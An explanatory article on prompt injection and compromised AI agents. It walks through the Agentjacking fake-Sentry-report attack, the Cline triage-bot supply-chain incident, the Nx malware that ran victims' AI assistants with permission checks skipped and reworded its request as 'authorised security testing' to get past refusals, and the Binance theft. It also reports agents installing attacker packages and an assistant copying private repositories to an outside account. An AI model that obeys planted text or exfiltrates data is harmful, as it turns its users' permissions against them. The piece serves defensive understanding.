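# How compromised AI systems become weapons, and how AI security tools become targets

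## What counts as a compromised AI system, and what defensive AI does

A compromised AI system is one whose behaviour an attacker can steer against the interests of the people it works for. Organisations now give AI systems passwords, access to private files and the ability to run programs. An attacker who gains control of one can use that access and exploit the trust that staff and other software tend to place in its output. Defensive AI is AI used for security work, such as detecting malware (hostile software), investigating alerts, reviewing code or testing systems for weaknesses. It carries its own risk because much of this work involves reading material that attackers may have written. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute showed that AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could run hostile code when a user had asked them only to check it (The Hacker News, 2026).

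### How an agent works

The tools in that experiment were agents, which are AI models that can act through tools, such as by running commands, reading files or sending messages. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that on its own can only continue the text it receives. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, therefore defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.

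The two work in a cycle. The scaffolding assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the steps so far and any outside material. The model reads this and writes a next step, which may be a request to open a file or query a database. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the whole again. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write one turn of the cycle as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

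action = A(S, U, H, C)

where A is the agent, S the standing instructions, U the user's request, H the history and C the outside content, such as a web page or an email.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent whether a login looks suspicious. The agent fetches some log entries, finds an unfamiliar address, looks it up on the web, then opens the account holder's recent email. After a few turns, the analyst's question is a tiny part of what the model is reading, and strangers wrote much of the rest. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) grades AI systems on five levels of autonomy, from a single answer to a single question up to continuous planning and learning. It rates the security risk higher at each level, partly because behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit.

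### Three routes to compromise

An attacker can reach an agent through what it reads, through its components, or through the computer it runs on and the credentials it uses.

Prompt injection compromises an AI system through text that the system reads as material to work on but follows as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in a web page, file, log or message for someone else's agent to read. In the indirect case Ying and colleagues describe, the attacker cannot alter the model, its standing instructions or its tools, and the user's request is innocent. The attacker changes only the outside content that the agent reads. This takes little effort because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and the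 cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an email that leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

Planted material can mislead an agent even if it contains no instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats false evidence as a separate weakness. If an agent takes tool results, retrieved documents and logs at face value, an attacker can feed it fabricated facts so that its own reasoning leads it to the wrong action. This matters a great deal for security tools because their whole output is a judgement about evidence.

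Attacks on an agent's parts happen earlier, often before the victim has installed anything. Attackers may tamper with the training data or build a backdoor into the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. Extensions are an easier target. The five-country guidance describes attackers who publish malicious tools under legitimate or similar names. It adds that agents choose tools partly by their written descriptions, so a persuasive description gets a tool used more often. These are supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or components the victims already trust. The build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software, is an attractive place to mount one because it usually holds powerful credentials.

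The last route is the most traditional. Attackers who gain remote code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's computer, can rewrite an agent's instructions or start the agent and give it orders. They can also bypass the model by stealing the secret keys that agents use to prove their identity to other services. Attackers can steal these keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or store them carelessly. Stealing a key arguably compromises the agent's identity rather than the AI itself, but the victim can hardly tell the difference, because in both cases the logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners compare a compromised agent to an insider threat.

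In practice, these routes overlap. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits those permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

Misuse differs from compromise in that the attacker uses an AI system obtained as an ordinary customer, for instance to get help writing malware. An intruder who gives orders to an AI tool on a victim's computer has taken over someone else's system, even if a paying customer might type the same orders. NIST draws a similar boundary and leaves misuse for cyberattacks out of its request. Harmful acts that no attacker caused are also separate from compromise. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their own models had broken into outside organisations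 during security tests.

### Why instructions and data mix

The phrase "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people pictured the attacker as a user coaxing a chatbot past its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) considered an innocent user whose model retrieves a page containing hostile text. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built around GPT-4. Their central observation was that for a model with retrieval, processing untrusted text is much like running untrusted code. They listed web pages, shared code and email read by an automated spam filter as possible carriers, so the targets they identified already included a defensive use of AI.

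Security engineers had seen something similar in SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a badly written program pastes a visitor's input directly into a command, an attacker can write input that the database runs as part of that command. The flaw is nearly thirty years old and has a proper remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so the database can never interpret a value as a command.

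Language models lack the fix that databases have for injection attacks, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a line telling the model to approve it. A database has separate mechanisms for commands and stored values, and a fix can keep the two apart. A model has a single mechanism, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, so it processes the recruiter's request and the candidate's line in the same way. Xu and colleagues similarly explain that the scaffolding around the model combines text from many sources into one stream, and that the model has no reliable record of who wrote which part or how much authority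 each writer has.

A model doesn't necessarily obey everything it reads. Ying and colleagues ran 629 indirect attacks on an undefended agent in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office settings. Attacks using six of the seven styles of planted text succeeded between 2% and 4% of the time, while those using the seventh succeeded 45% of the time. Only the wording of the planted text differed; the agent and its tasks stayed the same. One would expect such a difference in success rates if the agent had a learned tendency to ignore planted text, whereas a rule would have treated all seven styles alike.

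Developers can strengthen the tendency by training models to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, running detectors over incoming text, or marking outside content as data. In the same experiments, a marking method cut the 45% to 0.3%, but the agent then completed only 62.5% of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 85%. David C objects that all these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain. The article concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. That hedge seems right, since nobody has proved that a model with a firm boundary is impossible, but adding safeguards to current designs only makes an attack less likely. The problem also extends beyond the model. Drawing on the AI company Perplexity's experience of running agents for millions of users, Li, Zhang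 and colleagues (2026) write in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that agents upset older assumptions about the separation of code from data and about where one party's authority ends.

### The confused deputy

An older name for this problem with authority is the "confused deputy", from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating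 system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate permissions to do something they lack permission to do themselves. Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not mark which one a particular write relied on. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped for long, because the list of sensitive files kept changing and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are like keys that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Users must give the compiler the key to the file where they want the output, so they can't direct it to a file they have no key for.

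An agent is a deputy of this sort with many more permissions. The five-country guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on a company's machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because the system checks the agent's permissions, not the employee's. In indirect injection, the request comes from someone who isn't an employee.

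Hardy's repair works on a compiler because a programmer can find the line of code that writes the debugging output and attach the user's authority to it. An LLM has no such line. Its actions depend on all the text it receives, mixed together, so a programmer can't separate one party's wishes from another's inside the model. David C therefore calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises assuming that a successful injection can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that rule, the agent's permissions matter more than the model's capability.

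### The four jobs of defensive AI

File classification, the oldest of the jobs, is deciding whether a file is hostile or harmless. Developers train classifiers on large collections of both kinds, and some newer products also ask an LLM what the file's code does. A plain classifier produces a score and has no tools, so it gives attackers little to hijack. But other software uses the score to decide whether to quarantine the file or let it run, so attackers who can get their malware classified as harmless already have most of what they want.

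Alert triage takes place in the security operations centre (SOC), the team and software that watch an organisation's logs and alerts and respond to attacks. Older monitoring compares events with fixed rules and thresholds. When something looks wrong, the agents that Lazer and colleagues describe pull more logs, widen the search to related users and machines, and may begin containing the attack themselves. Logs record what outsiders did, often including text they chose, such as the name somebody typed into a login form. An agent that can contain an attack can presumably also cut off a harmless machine or account.

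In code review, an agent checks software for weaknesses or hidden malicious code before people rely on it. The code may come from an unknown contributor or a public library. The agent may need to build the code or run its tests to judge it properly, and if the review happens inside a build pipeline, the agent may have access to the pipeline's credentials.

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find the weak points before someone else does. An AI agent that does this probes the target, reads the reply and chooses its next move. It has attack tools by design, and whoever controls the target writes the replies it reads.

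Organisations have reasons to accept all this. Lazer and colleagues cite a worldwide shortage of nearly four million security workers and a market forecast that spending on AI for cybersecurity will grow from $24.8 billion in 2024 to $146.5 billion in 2034. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) judged that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". Yet the guidance it had issued with its partners in May advised using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and very little of a SOC's work fits that description. The July notice addresses this partly by recommending that organisations begin with lower-risk uses and widen an agent's powers as confidence grows. That is sensible as far as it goes, but an agent that reads hostile material is exposed to it from the first day of use.

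### The antivirus precedent

Attackers targeted security software long before any of it used language models. An antivirus program has to open and interpret every file that arrives, including malicious ones. That takes a lot of complex code for reading different formats, and an attacker can trigger any mistake in that code by sending a file. The program also runs with high privileges because it must be able to inspect and delete anything on the machine.

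In May 2017, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero team found such a mistake in the scanning engine behind Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus program. One component of the engine interpreted script code in the files it examined, and a specially made file could take control of the engine. An email attachment could be enough, even if the victim never opened it, because the engine scanned new files automatically. The engine also ran with the highest ordinary level of privilege on the computer and without a sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits what a program can access.

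Microsoft corrected the code within days, which was possible because the fault was a specific error in one component. In 2018 it also gave Defender the option of running inside a sandbox, which limits what an attacker can gain if a hostile file takes over the scanner again. This protection does not depend on finding every remaining error in the engine.

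## How planted text gives an attacker the use of an agent's permissions

An agent already has the means to run commands or send data, and it chooses when to use them partly based on what it reads. An attacker can therefore hijack it by writing some of what it reads, without needing a programming mistake like the one in Windows Defender.

### From a false error report to a developer's computer

In June 2026, Tenet Security published *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, which describes a test of this process from start to finish and calls the technique "Agentjacking". The test targeted coding agents, which write and repair software, often on a developer's own computer.

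The attacker first needs a place where outsiders can write text that the agent will later read. Tenet chose Sentry, a popular service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Websites that use Sentry often include a key in their public code so that their pages can report errors. Sentry documents this key as safe to publish because it lets people send reports but not read them. But anyone who copies the key can also send false error reports.

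Next the attacker plants the text. Tenet's researchers did this by sending false reports containing a section formatted like Sentry's own repair advice. The text has no effect until a developer makes a routine request for an agent to deal with the unresolved errors.

The agent then fetches the reports through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, and treats the planted advice as part of its task. Models have trouble separating instructions from data, and the planted text also fits the task here, because the developer has asked for a repair and the report appears to contain one.

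In the fourth step, the agent uses a tool it has permission to use. In this case, it ran a command that downloaded and started a package (ready-made software) from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Installing packages is normal work for a coding agent, but this package belonged to Tenet, and it ran with all the privileges of the developer's account.

Finally, an attacker who wants to steal data has to get it out. Tenet's package was a test, but a hostile one could have sent the developer's cloud and GitHub keys to the attacker's server. An attacker who only wants to delete or alter something can skip this step, so blocking outgoing data doesn't stop every hijack.

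Tenet counted 2,388 organisations whose published keys would let an attacker submit false reports. Those reports do no harm unless a developer has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to act on them. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026), agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test package, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. These hijacks in real organisations are much stronger evidence than the count of exposed keys. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of organisations where an agent read a false report.

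Tenet reports an 85% success rate against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes that figure to controlled tests, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* links it to the real targets. Either way, it presumably describes agents that had already fetched the planted report. It isn't an estimate of how many companies an attacker could break into.

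Agents ran the package even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June. Sentry added a filter for one specific string from the test but declined to attempt a deeper fix, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry had some reason to say so, because its business is passing on text from outside and it can't list every sentence that might mislead a model. The Next Web points out that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk.

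### Borrowed permissions and ordinary logs

Before the attack, a stranger with a Sentry key could only send error reports, but afterwards they could do whatever the developer could do. They gained all of this access through the agent, which served as a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. With the same report, an attacker would gain almost nothing from an agent that could only read one folder, but a great deal from one with administrator access, however little access the attacker had at the start.

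Tenet needed the agent to make one bad choice. After that, the model's resistance no longer mattered, because an ordinary program was running on the developer's computer and nothing it did depended on the model.

An access log typically records which account did what, to which file or service, and when. The system that produces the log checks whether the account has permission. In Tenet's test, a log would show a developer's account fetching error reports, installing a package and starting a program, all of which developers do every day. It would not show who had directed those actions. Tenet argues that security products miss the attack because they look for unauthorised behaviour, and every action here is authorised.

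Outgoing data can look just as ordinary. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, of an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories (the stores that hold its software projects) and build pipelines. The testers told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a key to an outside GitHub repository that they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive private repositories there. The company's controls allowed this because they permitted traffic to all of GitHub, including accounts that didn't belong to the company.

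In that exercise the testers persuaded the assistant directly rather than through planted text, although the last two steps were the same. It is also a single case with no count of failed attempts. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), in its March edition, describes an exercise in which testers did plant text. They used a permissions flaw in an application to save a prompt in another user's profile, and the application's agent then emailed them private data each time that user logged in. Criminals also use prompt injection. The September edition describes a group that used it to steer coding assistants and AI security scanners during a series of break-ins in March.

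Tenet probably goes too far in calling the attack invisible to every security control. It specialises in protecting agents while they run, and it concludes that the attack can now be caught only at that stage. In its March edition, Mandiant recommends watching the order of an agent's actions, for example a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. The sequence may look abnormal even when each action looks normal. This should work best for agents with narrow, repetitive jobs. It would help less against Agentjacking, because a coding agent might plausibly read about an error and then install a package.

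### The Cline incident

An attacker can also gain more from an agent than its listed permissions suggest. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers can install in their code editor or, in a command-line version, from npm. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an AI bot, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the bot could run commands on the machine it ran on. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which means the ability to run commands.

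The bot could read the project's code and write to issues on GitHub, but it could not change the code. But it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep to save time, with the job that published a new test version of Cline every night. An attacker who ran commands through the bot could overfill the cache so that GitHub discarded the legitimate files, then replace them with tampered ones. The nightly job, which had the keys for publishing Cline, would then load the tampered files.

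Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the flaw, describes in *Clinejection* two details that made matters worse. The nightly keys could also publish the main version of Cline, because the registries tied each key to a publisher or a package and did not distinguish test versions from finished ones. In November 2025, GitHub had also begun to discard excess cached files immediately instead of every 24 hours, which made the swap much quicker. Nobody reading the bot's list of permissions would have seen that an attacker could use an issue title to get the release keys. A list of an agent's permissions therefore has to include everything its surroundings let it reach.

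Khan tried the first step on a copy of the project, using his own Claude account. The bot, running Claude Opus 4.5, executed his code in every attempt. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no substantive answer to several messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. The management page that staff used to check their work showed no active keys. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan they had working Cline keys. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

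On 17 February someone used the surviving key to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. When Cline compared the files, the only change it found besides the version number was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users had not asked for. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the monitoring company StepSecurity detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the key.

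Accounts of the incident often say it affected about 4,000 developer machines, but neither Rizwan nor Khan gives a figure. If the number comes from downloads, it is at best a rough estimate of machines, because automated build systems also download packages and one developer may install a package several times. Although the attacker could have used the same key to deliver malware, Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the overall impact was low, partly because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

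Many reports also overstate the certainty that the intruder came in through the bot. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had described. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* goes further and describes someone finding Khan's public test before he published and using it to steal the keys. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of a cache-tampering tool that he had released. He calls the bot the most obvious way in but considers the point unclear. The bot was exploitable, and someone obtained and used a publishing key. They very likely got the key through the bot, but this remains an inference.

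### How often the attacks succeed

Khan's success in every attempt and Tenet's 85% are far above the rates that developers publish for their newest models. Most of those rates appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results and risks. Several recent cards use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes it as 1,130 distinct indirect attacks across 28 scenarios in which agents write code, use tools or operate a screen. A single attempt against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives further results from the same comparison, for an attacker with 15 attempts.

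| Model | Chance of success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | The Space Lab |

In September 2026 Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

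The ranking changes with the setting. When the agents worked in a web browser without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, which had done worse on Gray Swan's test. With safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. One safeguard scans incoming material for planted instructions, and another reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. The Decoder and The Space Lab don't give the number of attempts for these browser results, so the results can't be compared directly with the table. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker adapted to the model and had 200 attempts per scenario.

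A good benchmark score can therefore obscure a worse result elsewhere. Anthropic noted in June that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the same card records, without emphasis, that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking injection. It calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. Both findings can be true because one benchmark covers only some of the places where an agent works.

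That still leaves a wide gap between 0.2% and 85%. Newer models may explain part of it, because Tenet's test came before Opus 5. The choice of attack probably matters more. Gray Swan's figure averages many attacks and scenarios, whereas Tenet used one carefully prepared text in a situation where following advice was part of the job. The experiments by Ying and colleagues showed how much wording alone can matter. An attacker can use the best text available, so the average is a poor guide to what a competent attacker can do. Running Tenet's false report against Opus 5 would show how much of the gap is due to better models.

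### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A low rate per attempt can also mislead because planting text is cheap and attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker needs only one success, which gives

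chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is just under 10% with ten attempts and about 95% with 300. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 18%.

Measured success rates are lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan test, in November 2025, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. The match with the 63% in the worked example is a coincidence. For Opus 5, starting from 0.2%, the formula predicts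 about 3% after 15 attempts, and the measured figure was 2%.

Attempts are not independent here, largely because targets differ. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to an attack, and the attack succeeds 2% of the time on the other half. The average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded on about 87% of the vulnerable tasks, which is only 43% of all tasks, well below the formula's 63%. Putting an average rate into the formula overstates the attacker's success whenever the underlying rates are unequal. The formula also overstates success when the attacker repeats the same text, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again. Defenders may also notice the failed attempts and close the channel.

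An attacker who learns from failure pushes the result the other way, because each attempt has a better chance than the last. VentureBeat cites a related result from the testing company Promptfoo, which tried to persuade OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break its own rules. The success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the testers could continue over several turns. Someone who plants text in a stranger's error log gets much less feedback than testers who address the model directly. But an attacker can rehearse elsewhere, perhaps hundreds of times, before the one attempt the victim sees. Khan worked on his own copy of Cline's project with his own Claude account, so Cline could not have seen any failed attempts.

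Attackers who don't care which victim they hit can also target many at once. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the same false report could go to thousands of projects simultaneously. If each of Tenet's 2,388 organisations had one connected agent that followed the planted instructions 0.2% of the time, sending one report to each would hijack about five agents on average, whether or not the attempts were independent.

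## How intruders use the AI tools already installed on a victim's computers

In the Sentry and Cline cases, attackers got in through the agent. Attackers who have already broken into a computer by ordinary means, such as a tampered download, can start the AI tools installed there and give them orders directly. They don't need planted text, because the tools treat commands from the developer's account as the developer's own.

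Intruders have long preferred to use programs already on a machine, which is known as "living off the land", because programs the company installed itself attract less suspicion. An AI assistant suits this purpose well because staff trust it and it is usually signed in, so the intruder needs no AI account and the victim pays for the work. Few organisations watch it closely, since it normally reads files and runs commands. It can also search by meaning, whereas a script finds files that match patterns its author thought of in advance. For example, an agent could read a folder of notes and pick out the one that explains where the company keeps its backups. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes this use of the victim's own problem-solving tools as a step beyond custom scripts.

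An assistant on the same computer doesn't necessarily give an intruder more access. An intruder who can run programs as the developer can already open every file the developer can. The assistant only makes the intruder's work easier and helps hide it, unless it can also reach systems that the developer's account can't reach by itself. The two best-documented cases, an attack on users of the Nx software in 2025 and the theft from Binance in 2026, differ in whether the assistant had this extra access.

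### The Nx attack

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects, and developers download it from npm about 4 million times a week. On 21 August 2025 the project added an automated job that checked the titles of proposed code changes. The job pasted each title into a command, so an attacker could write a title that would run as code. Claude Code probably wrote the faulty contribution, according to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025).

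The maintainers removed the job from the main copy of their code, but an older copy still contained it. They had been reassured that the job held no secrets, but *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) explains that it had permission to start the project's publishing job, which held the npm key. The attacker used the first job to start an altered version of the publishing job that sent the key to an outside address. As at Cline, the attacker got the release keys through a title that any outsider could write, though here no AI bot processed the title.

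The first tampered version appeared at about 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Over the next two hours the attacker published 19 tampered versions of eight Nx packages. A user reported the problem at 00:30, and npm removed the affected versions of the main package at 02:44. The owner of the Nx organisation cut off the compromised account at 03:52, about five hours and 20 minutes after the first tampered version appeared. Some victims never chose to install anything, because an Nx extension for the VS Code editor fetched the newest version of Nx just to check the version number.

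The malware started as soon as the package was installed, on any system except Windows. An ordinary script in the malware collected GitHub and npm keys and the computer's environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords. The malware also looked for three command-line AI tools: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool in a mode that skips the usual permission requests and prompted it to list files likely to be valuable. The script then read every file on the list and uploaded everything it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where the attacker or anyone else could download it.

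Kurmi calls this the first known case of malware using developers' AI assistants in a supply-chain attack, while Snyk says it is likely one of the first.

### How much the AI tools contributed

The best figures come from Wiz, a cloud security company that collected leaked data from more than 1,000 cases. Its *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half the victims had at least one of the three tools. GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) puts the share at 33%, based on its own data.

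An installed tool did not always do what the intruders wanted. Some victims had run out of credit with the AI provider or had a faulty sign-in, and Claude Code sometimes required approval before it would skip its permission prompts. Claude refused in almost a quarter of exchanges. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because by default it could work only in the current folder. In many other runs, with all three tools, the search covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

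Wiz concludes that the AI search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian found that the malware tried an AI tool on 366 systems and got the requested list on 95 of them. Among more than 20,000 stolen files, Wiz found fewer than 100 different secrets that worked. It also saw no successful cryptocurrency theft, although the first version of the request targeted cryptocurrency wallets.

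Wiz counted more than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the whole attack, so the AI search accounts for less than 5% of them. GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets, about 1,100 of which still worked when it checked. Even measured against those 1,100, the AI search's share is below 10%.

The ordinary script also stole the GitHub keys used in a second wave of the attack. On 28 August someone began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories from at least 480 accounts. GitGuardian counted 10,767, containing 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 worked. GitGuardian thinks the attackers very likely needed only GitHub's normal programming interface to make the repositories public. The Nx attack would have been almost as damaging if no victim had had an AI tool installed.

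### Why the search did so badly

Haste is part of the explanation. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, compared 11 of the 19 tampered versions and found four different requests to the AI tools. The attacker had rewritten the request three times in about two hours, apparently testing it on real victims. McCarty, who leads research at the software security company Safety, then ran all four requests on a Mac set aside for the purpose.

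Claude always refused the first request, which asked openly for wallets and keys, while Gemini always carried it out. When the second request presented the search as authorised security testing, Claude complied. Wiz, however, links that wording to refusals by the tools on actual victims' computers. McCarty ran only a few tests, all on one computer, so his success rates are rough. His results may differ from Wiz's by chance or because people had set up their tools differently.

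In his test of the third request, Claude produced a list of files in two of ten runs, with the same text on the same machine. A safeguard that stops one run may not stop the next, so an intruder who stays on a computer can ask again. At that rate, five independent attempts would give about a 67% chance of at least one success.

The attacker also made little use of what an agent can do. In all four requests, the attacker asked for files mainly by name or type and told the tool to list them without studying their contents. An ordinary search command can do that, and Gemini used one. Claude answered the second request with a list of 181,071 files, so it did little to narrow the results. The one clear advantage over a script appeared when Gemini's first search command didn't work on a Mac. Gemini rewrote the command and ran it again, whereas a fixed script would have failed.

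GitGuardian suggests that the refusals may be an unintended but valuable security control. They did help in August 2025, but faulty set-ups, folder limits and a poorly designed request did as much to keep the yield low. A more patient intruder could avoid most of those problems. The Nx attack is therefore weak evidence that victims' AI tools are of little use to attackers.

It also gives little evidence about whether defenders would notice. StepSecurity, Kurmi's company, ran one of the tampered packages under its monitoring software, which flagged unexpected connections to GitHub during installation. The ordinary script made those connections. An intruder who used only the assistant and left its findings on the computer to read later would not have made them.

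### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The company published an initial report on 3 November, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* gives the fullest account of it. The report refers to three engineers as A, B and C.

Engineer A ran the systems that deployed wallet software. In June he searched for a popular AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed his credentials. By then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

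In September they approached engineer B through a genuine job site. A supposed project director arranged interviews with a fake HR representative and then with the "CEO" of a nonexistent company. Towards the end of the second interview, B downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer as instructed. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software missed. Binance called it "zero-day" malware, a term that suggests an unknown flaw nobody could have fixed. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes the vulnerability analyst Will Dormann, who objected that employees had simply run malware the company's protection failed to recognise.

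On 20 October the attackers used B's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the computers of engineer A and engineer C, who wrote wallet software. On A's computer they found a token, a stored credential that let its holder deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems.

Nine days later, between 17:15 and 19:56 UTC, the attackers logged in to C's computer, used the credentials stolen from A to deploy a container, and ran a script that reached the service for signing transactions from Binance's wallets. Starting at 20:05, five wallets sent the attackers 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes.

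The attackers also had the signing service approve an unusual kind of authorisation on the Ethereum network, which lets an account hand some of its powers to a program on the blockchain. The attackers controlled that program, which helps explain why the theft was hard to stop. Binance suspended withdrawals, but iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* reports that this alone could not block every transfer, and that staff had to work out new procedures for cancelling the authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

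The thieves did not need the wallets' secret keys. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi pointed out in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that Binance's own systems had signed the withdrawals. The signing service was ordinary software that acted as a confused deputy.

Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, The Block reported, and the company promised to cover its users' losses. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea rejects the accusation.

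### What Binance has not disclosed about the AI tool

Binance has not said what the internal tool was for, which model it used, what it had permission to do, or how the attackers got from it to two other people's computers. The company's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", could describe several different events.

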